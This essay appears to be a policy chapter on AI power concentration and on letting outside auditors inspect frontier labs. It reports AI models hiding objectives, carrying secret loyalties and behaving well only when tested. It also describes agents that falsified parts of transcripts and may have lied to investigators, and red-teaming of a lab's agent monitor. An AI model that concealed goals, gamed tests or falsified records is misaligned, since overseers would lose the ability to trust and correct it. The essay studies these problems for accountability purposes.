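If rivals are an important check on a usurper, merging the leading projects would weaken that check. Davidson and Hadshar examined such a merger in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They call it a rough research note, and they mostly treat "Western" as meaning American. The table shows what they expect if one project replaces several.

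| What changes | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Racing between Western developers | Less | Fairly high on the direction, low on the size |
| Racing between the United States and China | Unclear, with more racing as their best guess | Low |
| Concentration of power | More | Fairly high on the direction, low on the size |
| Protection against most thieves | Probably better | Moderate |
| Protection against theft by China | Unclear | Low |

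A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, but this benefit might be small. Regulation could also slow down several competing companies, and competition sometimes improves safety because companies look for faults in one another's models and want to appear responsible.

A single American project's effect on China depends partly on how far ahead America is. Combining every American developer's chips could lengthen that lead and leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China might merge its own projects in response, and bureaucracy might slow the American one. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

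Having one project instead of several would concentrate power. That project would have more resources, closer ties to the president, no competitors with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and little reason to sell its best models to anyone. Secret loyalties would be especially hard to find, because the only AI good enough to look for them would come from the project under suspicion.

**Security.** One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and the government would help protect them. It would also be a more tempting target. If it grew larger than all the separate companies combined, it might have more staff and buildings to protect.

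Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, though they call the question very uncertain. Their conclusion depends on how they weigh different disasters. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with unintended goals below 10 per cent, and someone who thinks the chance is much higher might accept more concentration of power in return for less racing.

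They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. Davidson later told AXRP that a very well-designed single project could be safer than the present situation, in which few rules restrain either companies or presidents. He thought several well-regulated projects would be safer still, and that much of the benefit could come from having just two. Each developer's AI could check the other's for secret loyalties, and if one company's AI controlled a military robot, the other's could have the power to shut it down.

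### More projects, more chances of a bad one

The best argument for a single project is that each additional one creates another chance for a reckless or malicious leader to do something terrible. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that might contain one capable of destroying civilisation, and on that view several projects would draw more balls than one.

Suppose each project has an independent 5 per cent chance of being dangerous. The chance that at least one is dangerous is 5 per cent with one project and 22.6 per cent with five. If a single dangerous project can cause a global catastrophe whatever the others do, for example by releasing an engineered disease, one project is much safer than five.

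A coup is different because the other projects can resist it. Suppose that each project has a 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous project always succeeds if it is alone, but rivals stop it nine times in ten. With five projects, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.5 per cent, half the risk with a single project. One project and five are equally risky if rivals stop about four attempts in five.

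Both calculations assume that the projects fail independently, but the projects may use similar methods and hire from the same pool of people. A government might also choose the leader of a single project more carefully than investors would, or it might choose an ambitious loyalist. The number of projects therefore matters less than whether one bad project could do irreversible harm before the others reacted. Such harm is more likely with a biological weapon than with a slow accumulation of political power.

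### A single project that may only train the base model

Forethought suggests an arrangement meant to combine the benefits of one project and several. A central project would be allowed only to pre-train models and test their safety. Pre-training is usually the first stage of training, in which a model learns general skills from an enormous amount of data. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them, for example by teaching them to follow instructions, and compete to sell them.

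If only the central project could do larger pre-training runs, Western developers would not race each other to do them. The project could not sell AI services or charge monopoly prices. The government could also forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, leaving it fewer ways to turn its technical lead into political power.

Three problems remain. A secret loyalty in the base model might survive in every company's version, so having many sellers would offer less protection than it appeared to. The companies could also race each other in the later stages of training, which produced much of the improvement in reasoning models. And the project would still have the newest model first. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its limits once it had huge power, and say they have seen no plan that seems nearly strong enough.

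They suggest a different rule for a world with several projects. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best model. That would limit how far the leader could pull ahead, but each buyer would hold another copy that could be stolen.

### What Claude Mythos shows about exclusive access

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release to the public. It limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

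A year earlier, Forethought had similarly recommended giving advanced hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems, under supervision, and sharing them more widely later. Releasing Mythos to everyone would have helped attackers before defenders had time to prepare. Restricting a model can therefore be sensible even though it gives a few organisations an advantage.

The restrictions also fell well short of the exclusive access that could help a usurper. The public knew the model existed and roughly who could use it, Britain's AI Security Institute tested it, and one of the partners was a direct competitor. The advantage was likely to be brief, since open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only months. However, faster AI research could make even a few months decisive.

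Nobody outside Anthropic had a formal say in who received its Mythos model. The company decided which organisations were important enough to protect and trustworthy enough to have it. The government can also restrict access, as its June order about Anthropic's foreign users showed. If a company and a president agreed on who should have such a model, their critics could be left without it. A law could require developers to give auditors and legislators from both parties access to any model they withhold from the public. It would also need to cover unannounced models, because a usurper would have most reason to hide those.

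## Whether outsiders can inspect a project without exposing its secrets

An auditor who examines an unannounced model will see things that rivals and foreign spies would like to see. For example, an American company might have just automated most of its research, with AI systems designing and running the experiments. It might be making progress ten times as fast as a year ago and have told nobody outside the company. Such a company would have secrets worth guarding, but it could share much of what it knows with little harm.

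### What the company knows

| Information | Value to a thief | Value to citizens | Who should see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Very high | Almost none | Auditors, who test the model on the company's computers and take no copy | Whenever an audit needs them |
| Training methods | Very high | Low, though they may explain why a model misbehaves | Evaluators working inside the company | During training |
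| Software flaws its models have discovered | High until someone repairs them | High for anyone who uses the software | The software's makers and a government security agency | At once, and the public after the repair |
| Capability levels | Moderate, since they show what is worth stealing | High | Evaluators, regulators and cleared legislators in full, the public in summary | Within days for officials, within months for the public |
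| Rules the models follow | Low | High | Everyone | Before the company uses the model |
| Who can command the models | Low | Very high | Everyone | Always |
| Incidents | Moderate, if they reveal a weak safeguard | High | Victims and regulators, then everyone | At once for victims and regulators, after repairs for the public |
| Usage logs | Moderate, since they contain research plans | High as evidence | Auditors, who check samples | Continuously |

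People will disagree about some of these ratings, but only the weights and training methods are clearly worth more to a thief than to citizens. The June 2026 framework from Amodei's company makes a similar distinction for security, under which developers would outline their defences publicly and give a government agency the details on request.

The chain of command is the easiest item for a project to publish, and usage logs are the best evidence of whether the project actually follows it.

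### Embedded evaluators

An evaluator embedded at this company would probably hear about the automated research within a week, because the staff would mostly be talking about it, but an outside tester who received only a finished model might never find out.

In September 2026 Amodei and Altman both promised to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It gave six people from METR office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic staff may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, confidential legal advice and the architecture of the models.

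METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks and access vary widely.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
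| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, confidential legal advice or architecture details |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months, and OpenAI chooses which staff it may interview |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, though the two have provisionally agreed on a study of monitoring |
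| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks, and no public results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "deep access" and says assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished models "based on what each evaluation needs". Critics object that OpenAI has too much say in deciding those needs. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent inquiry would not give the company so much control. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes the agreements, reaches a similar conclusion. It points out that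 the assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

By December, Anthropic had come much closer to the September promise than OpenAI had. The difference would matter a great deal at the imaginary company, which uses its most important model only internally. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor could study that model but could not tell the public what it found.

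Even evaluators with generous access run short of time. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their effort keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic compares the team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

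Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they judge. METR does not accept payment from developers for assessing them. Goodfire's independence is less clear, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion and thezvi thinks its role looks much like contract work.

### Graded access for accredited auditors

Most auditors do not need to work inside the company. Under graded access, each accredited auditor gets the access its task requires. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, since an auditor can have a lot of one and little of another. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term.

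At the imaginary company, a biosecurity laboratory might test the newest model without its safeguards for three weeks and learn nothing about how the company trained it. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty in the model would need its weights and training data. A congressional committee's staff would need the results of both inspections and the right to question the laboratory and the auditor.

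Anthropic already sorts its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Infobae. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission. METR is the only organisation on the top tier.

Outside evaluators can have good access to a model without being free to discuss it. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) tested a version without the usual restrictions and read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its account of the test.

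Secrets can also leak through each additional auditor. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and only a few people can see the most sensitive material. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in August, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A small non-profit can hardly match a large developer's defences against a state, so auditors should work with weights and training methods at the developer's own site.

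Accreditation for auditors hardly exists yet. Developers mostly choose their own auditors, so auditors who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

### What more access lets auditors find

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on access, which Anthropic ran. Researchers trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the automated graders used in training. They first trained it on invented documents claiming that these graders had 52 odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to satisfy most of these preferences and to conceal why it did so. The model also began to satisfy preferences that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned a general objective rather than a list of habits.

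Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it.

This evidence is striking but limited. It comes from one model and only one team with restricted access, and the teams also differed in their members and methods. The training data contained documents describing the model's strange preferences, so a team that searched the data well had a good chance of finding them. A real secret loyalty might leave less obvious traces.

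Later work qualifies this result by showing that deeper access is valuable only if auditors have methods that can use it. In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI investigator solved the same puzzle in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when another system combined the findings of many attempts. *AuditBench* (2026) tested AI investigators on 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries. The investigators did best with tools that only let them question a model, although tools for examining its inner workings sometimes helped.

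METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack tested outside access under real conditions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra came from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another safety group. OpenAI first invited them for two days at the end of July, then twice asked them back after they pointed out gaps in their data.

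The extra visits changed the report substantially. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit, they received a broader set of 1,196. They learned only then that "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the agents' messages, was part of an agent's name and not a stage of a project. To check that the records were now reasonably complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents that wrote well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

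OpenAI let the investigators interview nine researchers in some depth and request more data. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or use the unreleased model that made up about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or how well the company had handled its own inquiry.

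OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The investigators say that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, and that this influenced some of their wording. A legal right to investigate would remove that worry.

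Narrower assignments can also be productive. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new weaknesses.

### Checking redactions

Suppose evaluators write a report on a company's automated research, and the company blacks out a page. Readers cannot tell whether the page contained a training method or an embarrassing test result, but a reviewer who has read the uncensored page can at least tell them which.

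METR (2026) reviewed the five redactions in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic said four of them protected intellectual property. METR thought one of those four contained no intellectual property but was commercially sensitive. Anthropic made the fifth redaction for public safety, and METR would have also cited operational security as a reason. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have disadvantaged Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk.

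Reviewers can also correct a report before the public relies on it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of automated research, then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

A reviewer who can comment on a redaction usually cannot reverse it, and a company can withhold more than the passages it redacts. Each of the developers taking part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw without an announcement until it approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote that the exercise was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

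Apollo's terms at OpenAI handle one such problem sensibly. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, so readers at least know that something is being withheld.

### Publishing after a fixed delay

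A fixed delay stops a company from choosing the most convenient moment to publish. The Federal Reserve, for example, releases transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before the team publishes the details.

Delaying publication works best for information that loses its value to rivals on a predictable schedule. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, so a test score published after six months usually describes an ability that some competitors already have.

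Automated research would make that schedule too slow. At ten times the old pace, the imaginary company would make five years of progress in six months, so its report would describe a long-obsolete system. It would be better for the company to publish the results for each generation of models before it starts using the next one, or after six months, whichever comes first. It might need to wait longer to publish training methods, because a rival could still benefit from them.

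### Proving that nobody has changed a document

A company that publishes its records months after writing them has time to edit them. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, makes such edits detectable. The widely used SHA-256 procedure turns a file of any practical length into a number with 256 binary digits. Changing a single comma in the file changes the number, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same number.

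The imaginary company could use a hash for its incident log:

1. On 1 March it completes the log for February and adds a long random number to the file.
2. It computes the hash and publishes it, but keeps the file secret.
3. In September it releases the file, including the random number.
4. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches the one from March, the file is the same.

The random number prevents people from guessing the log's contents. Without it, if the log could contain only the words "incidents" or "no incidents", anyone could hash both and see which one matched.

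The company could also hash each entry separately and publish the list of hashes. If it then released only some entries, readers could check those against the list and count how many it had withheld.

Hashing costs almost nothing, and a frontier developer could use it today. The company Surety began printing hashes of its customers' records in *The New York Times* in the 1990s. But a hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was hashed, so it can't reveal that a log was false from the start. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that AI agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of them. Evaluators therefore need to check how a company creates its logs as well as how it stores them.

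### Proving a result without showing the model

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would have to guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, though he still does not know which one is red.

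Similar mathematics could let the imaginary company prove a test score:

1. It publishes a hash of its model weights, which fixes the model that the proof is about.
2. It agrees with a regulator on a test and a program for marking the answers.
3. It runs the test and computes a proof that this model received this score.
4. The regulator checks the proof without ever seeing the weights.

Computing the proof takes far more work than running the model. *zkLLM* (2024) reports proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 test questions would take one machine about 104 days if it handled them one at a time. Proofs about training are even harder. *Kaizen* (2024) needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition model with only 10 million parameters. Frontier models are vastly larger,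 so neither method is practical for them today.

Faster proofs would not improve the test itself. If a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, the company could give a valid proof of a misleading score.

### An AI auditor that reports only agreed findings

An AI auditor could read everything the company has and tell outsiders very little of it. The arrangement might work like this:

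1. The company and the regulator agree on an auditing model, its instructions and ten questions with yes-or-no answers. One question might be whether anyone has given the research systems instructions outside the published chain of command.
2. Both sides test the auditor on practice records that contain planted problems.
3. The auditor runs on sealed computers at the company, where it reads the logs, code and training data.
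4. The computers release the ten answers and delete everything else.

An inspection that gives outsiders only ten yes-or-no answers can convey just one of 1,024 possible messages, which is far too little to reveal a training method, let alone a model's weights. Some of the equipment for this exists. Recent Nvidia chips can run a program in a protected mode and sign a statement identifying the program, though outsiders would still have to trust the chip maker.

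The auditor's judgement is the main obstacle. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large part of the data, and others invented differences between datasets or uncritically accepted the attackers' point of view. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied to them, because about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

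However, the three could not have finished in the time they had without AI help. AI auditors are already useful at frontier scale as assistants whose work people check, but nobody could check that work with only ten answers and no underlying evidence.

### Whistleblowers as a fallback

All these methods need the company's cooperation or a law that compels it. If the company secretly refuses to cooperate, the public may depend on an employee willing to speak out.

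In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of speaking out. Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections* that people who did so could lose their vested shares under confidentiality agreements. The signatories asked for an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators, and for protection if that failed and they went public.

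California's SB 53 gives whistleblowers at frontier AI developers some protection. It forbids these developers from punishing a covered employee who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report, and can make it to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates on their response. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

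SB 53's whistleblower protection has large gaps. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only runs the imaginary company's research systems might not qualify. It does not cover contractors or disclosures to the press. Older California law protects employees more broadly when they report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, but secretly automating research may be legal.

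Outside evaluators are not on SB 53's list of protected recipients either. thezvi reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. Whether OpenAI was right to dismiss them or not, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

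The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would fill several of these gaps. The bill would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of dangers that break no existing law. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and go to court if it did not decide in time. They could win their jobs back and twice their lost pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Whistleblower protection was not among the leading AI proposals that AP listed on 4 December.

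Employees would face much greater legal risk for talking to outsiders if the government took over the project and classified it. Someone at a private company who talks to a reporter risks being sued and fired, but an employee of a classified project could also face up to ten years in prison for each offence under the Espionage Act, which has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. The employee could also lose the security clearance that the job requires, and courts rarely review the merits of decisions to revoke a clearance.

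Employees would still have lawful channels for disclosure, though the details would depend on which agency ran the project. Existing law protects them only if they have evidence of a "substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to provide about a system that nobody fully understands. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests extending protection to employees who reasonably believe that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

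An employee of a US intelligence agency can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. In August 2019 an inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence did not send it to the committees within seven days. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed without revealing its contents. They received it in late September, after a public dispute.
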